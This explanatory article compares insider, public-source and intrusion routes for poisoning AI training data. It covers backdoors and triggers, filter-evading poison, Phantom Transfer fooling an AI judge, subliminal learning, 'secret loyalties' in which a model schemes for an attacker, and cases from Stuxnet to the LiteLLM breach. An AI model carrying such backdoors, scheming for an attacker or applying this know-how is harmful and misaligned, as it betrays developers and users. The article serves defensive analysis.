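# Corrupting AI training data: insiders, open repositories and network intrusion compared

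## How training data is made and who can change it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on it misbehaves. Training data can include text, images, labels, ratings or recorded actions. Programmers write the code for ordinary software, and reviewers can read it. But an AI model learns its behaviour from patterns in its data, so someone who can change the data can change the behaviour without touching any code.

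Security writers disagree about whether an attacker would best reach training data through people who already have access to it, through sources that anyone can add to, or by hacking. Much of the disagreement depends on how developers put a training set together. Dozens of organisations may handle the material before it is used to train a large model, and each can change different things.

### What counts as poisoning

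NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In an invented example, a city charges delivery vans, but not minibuses, to enter its centre, and trains a model to tell the two apart in camera images. The training set holds 200,000 labelled photographs, of which 1,000 show vans labelled "minibus".

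The poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has corrupted, is then 0.5%. For language models, researchers often measure this rate in tokens, the word fragments the models process. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, define it as the fraction of tokens that come from poisoned examples, and tested rates from 0.1% down to 0.001%. Rates by document and rates by token are not comparable, because one planted comment on a long web page makes the whole document count as corrupted but corrupts only a few of its tokens.

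NIST uses the term "label flipping" for attacks that change the labels but not the pictures. Suppose all 1,000 mislabelled vans have a yellow roof rack. The model may learn to label vans with yellow racks as minibuses and still classify every other van correctly. It then has a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, and the roof rack is the trigger. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, a random string of letters or a context, such as signs that a piece of code belongs to a government agency. Backdoors require more of the attacker because the trigger has to appear again once the model is in use, which in this example means somebody has to fit yellow racks to vans.

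The usual measure of a poisoning attack's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If testers show the city's model 200 new photographs of vans with yellow racks and it classes 150 as minibuses, the rate is 75%. Successful backdoor attacks frequently exceed 90%, according to *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. When the attacker only wants general damage, the term refers more loosely to how far the model's overall performance has fallen.

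Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model worse, such as causing a city model to confuse vans and minibuses at random. They use "model subversion" for attacks that make a model serve the attacker's interests, such as causing it to let one delivery firm's vans in free. They expect ordinary performance tests to expose sabotage fairly easily. Subversion, as they define it, includes political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough questions, and backdoors, which can stay inactive throughout an evaluation. It also includes "secret loyalties", where a model would scheme for the attacker without any trigger, though they expect these only of more capable models.

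### From source to model

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, mostly uses material from the web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read. Much of this material comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Its pages make up 97% of the documents in the open training collection Dolma 3 and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

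Graf and colleagues divide control over such a page among three parties. The site's owner decides whether strangers can post on it. The operator of the crawler, the program that copies the pages, decides which pages to copy and how to turn them into plain text. The model's developer then filters the result. A stranger can add a comment, and the owner can change or delete anything on the live page, but neither can change a copy the crawler has already made.

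To estimate how much posted text gets through, Graf and colleagues planted test comments in stored copies of web pages rather than on live sites. Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% had a comment system. Conversion to plain text preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still carried one passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison overstates the attacker's influence, because an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, and because each page counts in full even though the comments average fewer than 40 words. Text in automated advertisements did not appear in the extracted pages.

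Outsiders can get some idea of which websites are important sources of training data. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the official template for this summary requires a list of the websites that supplied the most data. The rule is meant to serve copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, but attackers can also read the list.

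Who can tamper with web data depends partly on whether and how someone maintains it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, distinguishes between curated lists, collected snapshots and raw crawls. A curated dataset such as LAION-2B is a list of links to images, and the owner of each linked domain controls the image. If the owner lets the domain lapse, a buyer can replace the image. Wikipedia is a collected source. Anyone can edit its text and other editors can reverse the change, but a twice-monthly snapshot preserves whatever is on the page at that moment.

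Curators can store a cryptographic hash with each link so that a downloader can reject a substituted file. The hash is a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. This check doesn't work for raw crawls, which have no approved original to check against. Links also break without anyone attacking them. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that some developers publish links for legal and storage reasons, and that the content can change or disappear, as the books portion of the RedPajama dataset did.

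Many organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data themselves, so they buy it or download an academic set. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that this dependence creates an opening for both supply-chain attacks and insiders. Until delivery, the seller's staff and suppliers can add, alter or delete any record. The buyer can inspect the data and ask for a certificate that it contains no known corrupted data, but has seldom seen how it was made. Hershkovitz adds that one compromised data broker can pass the same skewed dataset to many customers.

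Annotators, whom developers or their vendors pay to label, rate or write examples, have narrower powers. A typical labeller can set labels for the items in their own work queue but cannot change the pictures or anyone else's queue. This is still enough access for label flipping, and Smith and Ingram cite an experiment in which false labels alone planted a backdoor. Vendors often give the same item to several workers and combine their answers, but this safeguard depends on most workers being reliable. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Carelessness probably explains much of that, and it makes deliberate mislabelling much harder to detect.

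Post-training, which shapes how a pre-trained model behaves, uses much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. These include example answers for the model to imitate, pairs of answers labelled with which is better, and practice tasks with automatic scoring. Other AI models now write some of this material, so the makers of those models can also influence it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that corrupting post-training data usually requires inside access because developers keep it private, whereas anybody can try to poison pre-training data from outside. An exception is when a developer trains on users' "thumbs up" ratings of answers, since any user can then add a record. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet the private datasets less strictly, which is plausible but a conjecture.

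Finally, the material sits in storage while scripts clean it, remove duplicates and convert it into the format the training program needs. Engineers and administrators can add, alter or delete almost anything at this stage, and so can an intruder with an engineer's account. Their edits can also escape the earlier filters. Deletion matters as much as insertion, because if someone quietly removes correctly labelled vans from the city's set, the remaining wrong labels have more influence on the model.

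The NSA advises developers to protect data against insiders and network intruders from the moment they take it in. Its main tool is provenance, a record of where data came from and who changed it. Each person who revises a dataset should sign the revision, and no one should be able to rewrite old entries in the log of changes.

### Sorting attacks by how access was gained

Those points of entry can be grouped into three routes by how the attacker gained the ability to change the data. In human-enabled delivery, a person trusted with access misuses it or lets someone else misuse it. In public-source poisoning, the attacker uses a source open to everyone and needs no special permission. In digital intrusion, the attacker breaks into a computer or an account.

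Existing schemes classify attackers a little differently. Zingg and colleagues distinguish an outsider who posts malicious data, a malicious insider and a malicious developer. The developer already owns the data, so it needs no route to it. Hershkovitz groups "employees, contractors, or intruders" as insiders, because all of them can reach the training set directly. That grouping makes sense for studying what they can do to a model, but it is less useful for comparing routes, because employees and intruders call for different defenses, such as background checks for employees and strong passwords against intruders.

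Most hard cases yield to the same test:

- A false persona spends a year making useful contributions to an open dataset, and its managers grant it maintainer rights, the power to approve changes. This is human-enabled delivery, even if all contact was online and the name was invented, because the managers chose to extend trust. While the persona could only propose changes, as any stranger could, it was using a public source.
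- An attacker steals a labelling vendor's password, or tricks an employee into typing it on a fake page. This is digital intrusion: nobody decided to give the attacker access. If the employee knowingly sells the password, the attack is human-enabled.
- A stranger buys a lapsed domain to which an image dataset still links. The purchase is lawful and open to all, so the route is a public source.
- A worker signs up to a labelling platform that accepts nearly anyone. The trust is thin, but a client still assigns the work and accepts the result, which makes the route human-enabled.

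Real operations may combine these routes. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials at an AI company, study its data filters and then flood public code repositories with corrupted data that will pass them. They use the stolen credentials only to gather information. Human agents could help in a similar way, or they could plant the data themselves from inside a foreign laboratory, a possibility Hershkovitz takes from an article by Aaron Conti.

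### The same photographs by each route

In the city example, the 1,000 photographs of vans with yellow roof racks could reach the training set through an insider, an open repository or a network intrusion.

| | Human-enabled delivery | Public-source poisoning | Digital intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the batch arrives | A contractor hired to photograph and label vehicles submits it with other work | Someone posts it, with the caption "minibus", on a photo site that the city's supplier copies | Someone logs in with a stolen vendor password and copies it into storage |
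| Access | A contract and a work account | An ordinary user account | A working password or a software flaw |
| Precision | The contractor chooses pictures and labels, within the limits of the job | The poster chooses what to post, but not what the supplier collects or keeps | The intruder chooses any records within the account's reach, perhaps after the last filter |
| Records | Contract, payments, submissions under the contractor's name | Posting account, web address and date, possibly no real name | Login records and changed hashes, with edits under an innocent employee's name |

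The less precisely attackers can control what enters the final training set, the more attempts they need. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting n poisoned items into the set takes about n/p attempts. For example, if one posted photograph in ten survives collection and filtering, the poster needs 10,000 pictures to get 1,000 into the set. Graf and colleagues apply the same calculation to web comments. They estimate that an attacker would need between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the set, the number that sufficed in an earlier experiment. The contractor and the intruder need much closer to one attempt per item, though a quality check may still catch the contractor's items.

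The effect on the model does not depend on the route. In every case, the training program receives an image and the word "minibus", with nothing to show whether a contractor submitted the pair or a stranger uploaded it. The resulting models would differ only by the chance variation that Zingg and colleagues describe in large-scale training, where two runs on the same data yield different parameters. One route can therefore have an advantage over another only in which data the attacker can place, how reliably, and at what risk of discovery.

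An investigator who finds a backdoor by testing the model learns nothing about who put it there. That evidence is in contracts, upload histories and login records, if anyone kept them. Even a fully published dataset may not show who was responsible. Zingg and colleagues observe that a backdoor in a developer's training data is hard to attribute to the developer, because another party could have poisoned the material before the developer collected it.

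## The case that trusted people are the strongest route

The route makes no difference to the finished model, so the argument for using people has to rest on which data they can change, how reliably, and at what risk. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, made that argument most clearly in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article for the Lieber Institute's blog on military law at West Point. Most of the article is a legal case for corrupting the military AI of countries such as China and Russia as covert action. In a short passage on method, Conti suggests that the most effective way to deliver the corrupted data "may be" to place military sources or intelligence agents in a foreign laboratory, an academic pipeline, a military procurement contractor or a repository of training data, where they can reach the data directly.

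### Conti's four claims

Conti writes that this kind of access allows "persistent, tailored poisoning that is difficult to detect and nearly impossible to attribute". These are four separate claims, and an agent could achieve one but not another. Conti gives little explanation for them, but there is a sensible argument behind each.

Persistence matters because developers refresh their datasets and retrain their models. A stranger's planted page may drop out when the developer changes a filter, and an intruder may lose access when someone resets a password. An employee still has access the next day and can add more poisoned data. The slow poisoning Conti has in mind, where small distortions build up over time, needs that lasting access.

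The word can also describe the harmful behaviour itself. Who supplied the data doesn't affect that behaviour, but an insider may be able to add the poison late in training. Banerjee points out in a blog post that poison added in pre-training has to survive post-training, which gives the developer several opportunities to train it out.

The claim about tailoring looks strongest for military systems. Conti's example is a drone that tells enemy vehicles apart and, after poisoning, misidentifies American ones. An attacker would need to know which vehicle types the model distinguishes, what its sensor images look like and how the labels work. A military is unlikely to publish any of that, but people on the project would know it. Conti also wants triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, to limit harm to civilians, which requires even finer control over the data.

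Defenders could detect either the corrupted data or the person supplying it. A contractor's batch arrives through an approved channel, in the right format and mixed with genuine work, so a filter has fewer signs of tampering to detect. Conti asserts that human delivery can "evade even sophisticated anomaly detection". But Conti also says that China and Russia check their supply chains, validate datasets and monitor models live, and accepts that these measures make sustained poisoning harder. The slow approach also increases the risk of detection, since somebody might inspect any extra batch.

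The claim about attribution is the hardest to defend as written, since a contractor works under a recorded name. Conti may mean only that investigators could find the bad labels but fail to prove intent, or could identify the person but not the government behind them. Both are plausible, but investigators can also question an employee, who may confess.

Conti recommends human delivery when hacking "would be too risky or attributable". Elsewhere in the article, however, Conti says a compromised engineer working for the adversary would give the greatest chance of success but is also "the most difficult and highest risk" option. Both statements could be true if the engineer bears most of the risk while the sponsoring state stays hidden, though Conti does not argue this. Conti offers gradual poisoning and well-hidden backdoors as alternatives to the engineer. These methods don't provide access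 to the data, so somebody would still have to put the corrupted data in.

Conti cites no poisoning case or experiment for any of the four claims. To show that the idea "is not hypothetical", Conti cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which reports that China produces more AI talent than any other country and that over 90% of the Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after graduating. Those figures show that researchers cross borders, but not that any of them could corrupt a dataset unnoticed. They are also more relevant to the threat to American laboratories than to the operation Conti recommends, because a graduate who stays in the United States is not working in a Chinese laboratory.

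Hershkovitz's memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) repeats the idea in nearly Conti's words, describing "persistent, tailored poisoning that is difficult to detect or attribute". The footnote cites only Conti, so the two publications count as one opinion. Hershkovitz adds a useful distinction, citing Conti among several sources. Insiders with a grievance tend to cause conspicuous damage, while "co-opted" insiders, recruited by a state or a rival, plant subtle flaws meant to last. Conti's argument depends on finding co-opted insiders.

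### What inside access adds in post-training

Banerjee and Aarne give the technical reasoning that Conti leaves out. They argue that an attacker usually needs inside access to reach private post-training data, and that once inside, the attacker can also study how the company filters its data and write poison that will get through. By comparison, they call poisoning public pre-training data "spray and pray."

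One of their calculations illustrates how much an insider might gain from knowing the filters. In the experiment where 250 poisoned documents were enough, those documents contained about 287,000 tokens. Suppose a developer's filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An outsider would have to plant 287 million tokens for 287,000 to get through, while an insider who could write text that evades the filter would need to plant only 287,000.

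However, the same figures suggest that outsiders could also corrupt training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion parameters, and 287 million tokens would be less than 0.0003% of its training text. They assume that 250 documents would still be enough at that size, although the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters.

Access to the developer's own model could matter as much as knowledge of its filters. Banerjee describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers prompted one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although owls appeared nowhere in the data. The researchers call this subliminal learning, and it works only if both models descend from the same base model. To use the method against a company's private model, an attacker would need a compromised version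 of that model and a way to get its output into the training set, and few outsiders have either.

Other new methods reduce what an insider has to know. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, which corrupts post-training data so subtly that an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. Someone using such a method would hardly need to study the company's filters first. The insider's main advantage would then be the ability to add data to a private dataset.

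How much an insider can see or change depends on the job. Banerjee and Aarne think junior researchers and engineers pose a risk because they work directly on training and attract less attention than executives. A labelling contractor may know almost nothing about the filters. Even an engineer may know only part of the system if the company follows Banerjee and Aarne's advice to split the work on filters between teams.

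A more serious gap in the argument for using people is that inside access does not require a trusted person. An intruder with an engineer's password can read the same filters and edit the same files as the engineer. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the attackers learn about the filters by stealing credentials. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as only moderately likely to attack, partly because the legal penalties are severe, and they expect states to use both network intrusion and recruitment. They make a good case for the value of inside access, but it doesn't settle whether recruiting an insider is a better way to get it than stealing a password.

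### Operation Merlin

States have used people to sabotage each other's technology. Banerjee names two public examples, both directed at Iran's nuclear programme, and warns that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about. Failures can stay secret too, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often such operations work.

In the older case, Operation Merlin, the CIA gave a Russian scientist "realistic but ultimately flawed nuclear plans" to pass to Iranian officials, as appeal judges Diaz and Traxler wrote in *US v. Jeffrey Sterling* (2017). The scientist, whom the CIA called Merlin, later described the delivery to a jury, according to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*. In February 2000 he went to Vienna with incomplete blueprints for a firing set, the part that sets off a nuclear weapon's explosives. The blueprints contained dozens of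 hidden errors, which the CIA hoped would make Iranian engineers waste years of work.

Merlin had trouble finding Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and when he found it, nobody answered the door. He pushed the envelope into a mailbox and covered it with a newspaper. He had been told to leave an American address for replies, but he thought that would look suspicious and left an email address instead. The Iranians never wrote back. Merlin testified that he and senior CIA officials still considered the mission a success.

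The preparation was much more careful than the delivery. Prosecutors wrote in the *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015) that the CIA had developed the programme over many years with experts at a national laboratory, that it depended on two Russian assets, and that the government had also used it against other countries. They were seeking a long prison sentence, so they had good reason to stress the programme's value.

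Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak trial of CIA whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*, a critical account of the trial, reports that the first offer took three and a half years to prepare and that a "red team", a group testing the plans as an adversary would, managed to use them within five months. According to The Irish Times' *US agency accused of Iran gaffes on nuclear weapons*, the journalist James Risen claimed in a book that the courier tipped off the Iranians about the defects and that the CIA may have helped Iran towards a bomb. Merlin told the jury that parts of the book were completely untrue, including the claim that he had second thoughts about the mission.

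The case does show that a government was willing to spend years tailoring corrupted technical material to a rival's weapons programme, and to send a person to deliver it. This gives some support to Conti's claim about tailoring, but none to the claim about persistence, since Merlin made one delivery and received no answer.

The CIA's role became public through a disclosure on the American side. The jury found that Jeffrey Sterling, the CIA officer who had handled Merlin, told Risen about the operation. Sterling denied this. A human operation needs handlers and planners, any of whom may disclose it.

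Merlin also had no position in the Iranian programme, unlike the agent Conti describes. He left his material where the target might pick it up, which makes him closer to someone posting corrupted pictures on a public site. An engineer who reads blueprints may spot an error, correct it and keep the rest, whereas nobody checks most training data item by item. But a single error matters more in a blueprint, since one wrong dimension can ruin a device and one wrong label among 200,000 photographs would probably do nothing.

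### The courier for Stuxnet

The other case is closer to what Conti proposes. Stuxnet was a computer virus that destroyed uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's underground plant at Natanz. It altered how the centrifuges ran while showing the operators normal readings. The plant had no internet connection, so the virus had to get in another way.

*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant, published the story in Dutch. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the AIVD created two companies with Iranian employees, references and a record of past work. The first never got into Natanz because the Iranians were suspicious of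 how it was set up. The second, an installation firm, got an engineer into the plant several times as a technician. He collected information about the computers controlling the centrifuges, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the Stuxnet virus. Around September 2007, he carried the virus in on a USB stick.

De Volkskrant later changed important parts of this account. In 2019 it described the courier as an Iranian. In January 2024 it named him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer with business in Iran and an Iranian wife, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). He died in a motorbike crash two years after the operation. SecurityWeek reported that one source now said the virus was in a water pump he installed. It is unclear whether he knew what he was doing.

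All of this comes from one substantial line of reporting by de Volkskrant, which spoke to dozens of people over two years, 19 of them from the Dutch services. Official sources have neither confirmed nor denied it. In a written answer to parliament, the Dutch interior minister cited a legal duty of secrecy and refused to discuss any Dutch involvement (Sneller and De Jonge, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66) aan de Minister-President*). The intelligence committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, met ministers about the reports and saw no reason to ask further questions. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, cybersecurity researcher Wouter Scherpenisse cautions that the AIVD's active participation "cannot be stated with certainty".

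If the reporting is right, the courier did what Banerjee and Aarne expect of an attacker with inside access. He learned how the target worked, and his employers then gave him something adapted to it. He also crossed a gap that a remote intruder could not. This is the best argument for using people against a military that keeps its training data on an isolated network. The argument is weaker for a company whose engineers log in over the internet, where a stolen password might give an intruder the same access.

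The case also lends some support to Conti's claims about detection and attribution. According to NL Times, Stuxnet spread around the world and was discovered by researchers in 2010 only after its makers had released newer versions through five Iranian suppliers. The version the courier carried in had apparently gone undetected. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* notes that the US and Israel have never acknowledged the attack, though most experts attribute the virus to them. The courier was not publicly named for more than sixteen years, and the first reports got his nationality wrong.

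But the human infiltration may have leaked two years before anyone discovered the virus. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) quotes a report in the newspaper De Telegraaf that the AIVD had run a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, and had recently recalled an agent. It is uncertain whether this was the same operation.

Stuxnet differs from corrupted training data in what happens after delivery. Stuxnet could copy itself, so one successful visit might be enough. Mislabelled pictures can't copy themselves, and they have no effect until a developer trains a model on them. An agent would have to place enough of them, get them past cleaning and quality checks, and hope that the developer didn't replace the dataset in the meantime. Stuxnet's planners spent about three years getting their courier into position, and an AI developer may go through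 several datasets and models in that time. The planners could also expect broken centrifuges as a sign of success, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

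## The case that hacking is the more practical route

Getting a person into position can take years, as it reportedly did for the Stuxnet courier, but hacking can be much faster. In March 2026 hackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular programming tool, to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before the registry blocked them. The companies affected included Mercor, which produces training data for several leading AI developers.

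Security researchers who study intrusion mostly describe what attackers can reach and don't compare hacking with recruiting insiders, but their findings suggest hacking has some practical advantages. An intruder doesn't have to find an employee with the right job, win them over and rely on their silence. If one company's defences hold, the intruder can try another the next day with the same tools. Hackers can also work from a country that won't extradite them, so a failed operation need not lead to an arrest.

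All of these advantages help an intruder get in, but it is much less certain that the intruder could then corrupt the data well enough to change a model.

### What an intruder can reach

IBM's X-Force Red team breaks into clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes seven scenarios that the team has carried out against the systems companies use to train models. All of them depend on a valid password or access key, which attackers find in places such as shared folders, internal wikis and public code repositories. In one scenario, a data scientist had left a password in plain text in a notebook (a document for writing and running code), and the password gave access to the server that tracked the company's models.

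An intruder with an engineer's account can edit stored records directly, but changing a processing script has a wider effect because the script may handle every record each time the developer rebuilds the dataset. In the city example, a change to the deduplication script could discard correctly labelled vans from the dataset while leaving the original photographs untouched. Hawkins notes that training systems commonly fetch and run updated code automatically, so control of the code repository can be enough to affect the training machines.

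A vendor's account gives access to data before the developer receives it. A build system, which automatically tests and publishes software, often holds the passwords for releasing new versions, so an intruder there can reach everyone who installs them. A model registry stores trained models that are ready for use, and an intruder who can replace one does not need to corrupt any training data.

Hawkins calls tampering with stored models "model poisoning", but in the X-Force scenarios the attacker hides a program in the model's file and leaves what the model has learned unchanged. The program gives the attacker control of any machine that loads the file. So the scenarios are good evidence that intruders can get close to training data, but the team didn't test whether they could corrupt it usefully. The scenarios also suggest that stealing a model is easier than altering one. On one cloud platform,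 an account with read-only permissions could copy a model, but replacing it required write access to storage.

Attackers who control the hardware may not need to tamper with training. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a hardware security company, published a report on attacks against the machines that run finished models. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the attack demonstration as a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. To run a model, a computer loads its weights, the numbers that determine its output, into memory. An attacker with enough control of the machine can change them there, after the model file has passed all the usual checks. The report calls this an "integrity gap", as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

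In *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) describes two of the demonstrations. The researchers raised one model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan, and made another advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) quotes the report as saying that an attacker could also bias a model towards writing a particular insecure pattern into code. Someone poisoning training data might want the same result, but would have to wait for a training run to get it.

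Nvidia told reporters that strong protections on memory access block this kind of attack. The altered weights would presumably also last only until the operator reloaded the model, and only on the machines the attacker had reached, whereas poisoned training data affects every copy of a model. Eclypsium's undated page *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* claims that attackers could plant a lasting backdoor in the built-in software of Nvidia's DGX servers and use it to control training datasets. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and the page claims only that this one is possible, not that it has happened.

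### The malicious LiteLLM releases

Developers use LiteLLM to connect their programs to AI services. The hackers got to it through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws and that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, openly describes three mistakes by the company that made this possible (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The build system was not set to use a fixed version of Trivy, so it ran one that the hackers had already tampered with. Every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing new releases.

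On 24 March the hackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), this bypassed the project's normal release process and left its source code on GitHub unchanged. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud access keys and database credentials and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's own. This counts as digital intrusion because, although anyone can publish their own project on PyPI, a stranger has to steal access to publish a new version of someone else's.

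LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The download count of 119,000 supports the longer figure. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only about 80,000. The number of companies affected must be far smaller than the download count, since one company's automated systems may install the same package many times.

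The hackers were partly unlucky. *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, by the security company Trend Micro, explains that a bug in the malware started an endless series of processes and crashed a machine, which gave the attack away. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that FutureSearch made the first report to PyPI, and that hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion with spam. Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed better-written malware. That is probably too strong, because PyPI also relies on outside researchers who regularly scan its packages, but the theft might well have gone on for longer.

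Datadog Security Labs traces the hacking campaign through Trivy, the software registry npm, Aqua Security's internal code repositories and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM. Three days after LiteLLM, the hackers compromised Telnyx, another Python package. According to PyPI, the malware in such a campaign steals credentials from developers' machines, and the hackers use some of them to publish malicious versions of more packages. A recruited employee usually gives access to only one employer, but this campaign is good evidence that hackers can repeat an intrusion against many targets.

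### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that the company's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a security breach and told Nolan it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the contents, based on court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The files may include names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. A class action filed against Mercor in California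 on 1 April concerns the risk of identity theft to contractors and customers.

The AI developers worried instead that Mercor's files could reveal how each of them selects data, instructs labellers and trains its models, because Mercor works for several competitors at once. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. The Next Web is inconsistent about Anthropic, reporting in one place that the breach had triggered an investigation there and in another that the company had not commented publicly.

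Security firms blame the malicious LiteLLM releases on a group called TeamPCP, while Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach of Mercor. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believe the two groups have been working together. Nolan reports that it was unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data, and Mercor did not answer specific questions about the gang's claims.

In the coverage up to early April 2026, neither Mercor nor anyone else reported that the hackers had altered training data. All the specific allegations concern theft. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets "may have been compromised", but that could just mean somebody copied them. None of the categories in The Next Web's breakdown is a training dataset.

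Even so, the breach weakens one of the arguments for using insiders. Mercor produces post-training data, which Banerjee and Aarne expect outsiders to have trouble reaching. If the reports are right, hackers gained deep access to the company's systems without recruiting anyone. They may also have taken information about how developers choose and label their data, which is part of what makes an insider useful. A later attacker could use that information whichever route they took.

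The Mercor breach is weak evidence about whether hackers could corrupt training data undetected. Lapsus$ wanted money, so it announced the theft and published samples. To poison a model, an attacker would have to alter the vendor's records and keep the change secret until the developer had finished training, and nobody is known to have attempted that at Mercor.

### fast16 and the sabotage of calculations

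The older cases that people compare with LiteLLM also mostly involved theft. Nolan mentions a 2023 attack in which one gang exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to breach hundreds of organisations. However, at least one documented hacking tool was designed to make technical results subtly wrong.

*fast16* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne, analyses malware from 2005, two years before the courier reportedly carried Stuxnet into Natanz. The malware looked for particular programs as a Windows computer read them from disk, and changed their instructions in memory according to 101 rules. One of the changes scaled numbers inside the program's calculations, which would produce small but systematic errors. When SentinelOne compared the rules with software of the period, the closest matches were three packages for simulating things like car crashes, the strength of buildings and the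 movement of water. One of them, LS-DYNA, appears in public reporting on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research.

An engineer could have exposed the errors by repeating a calculation on a clean computer. The malware's developers seem to have expected this, because it copied itself to other machines on the same network so that they would give the same wrong answer. It did not install itself if it found certain security products. Somebody uploaded its main component to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, nearly a decade before SentinelOne's report. Only one of those programs flagged it, and with limited confidence.

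fast16 is a closer precedent for data poisoning than the Mercor breach, because in both fast16 and data poisoning the victim relies on output that looks normal and is wrong. It also suggests that attackers can tailor sabotage without an insider. The authors needed detailed knowledge of the target programs, but they could have got it by studying copies on their own computers. A private training set is harder to study in advance, since an attacker would first have to break in and read it.

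Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls the malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says its makers deployed it against Iran. But SentinelOne names no victim and has not identified all the programs that fast16 was meant to alter, so whether the malware ever spoiled a real project is unknown. The name "fast16" appears in a list leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017, with a note to the agency's hackers that there was "nothing to see here". Hacking operations leave documents that can leak, just as the CIA's plans for Operation Merlin did.

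### Difficulties for an intruder

An intruder may not understand the data. Suppose someone breaks into the city's storage and finds four folders of vehicle photographs, each with slightly different labels. An employee would know which folder the team will use for the next model, which errors the checkers look for and which odd-looking records are normal. The intruder can try to learn this from documents and messages, but that takes time and means opening more files. If the intruder picks the wrong folder, the altered photographs won't be used to train the model.

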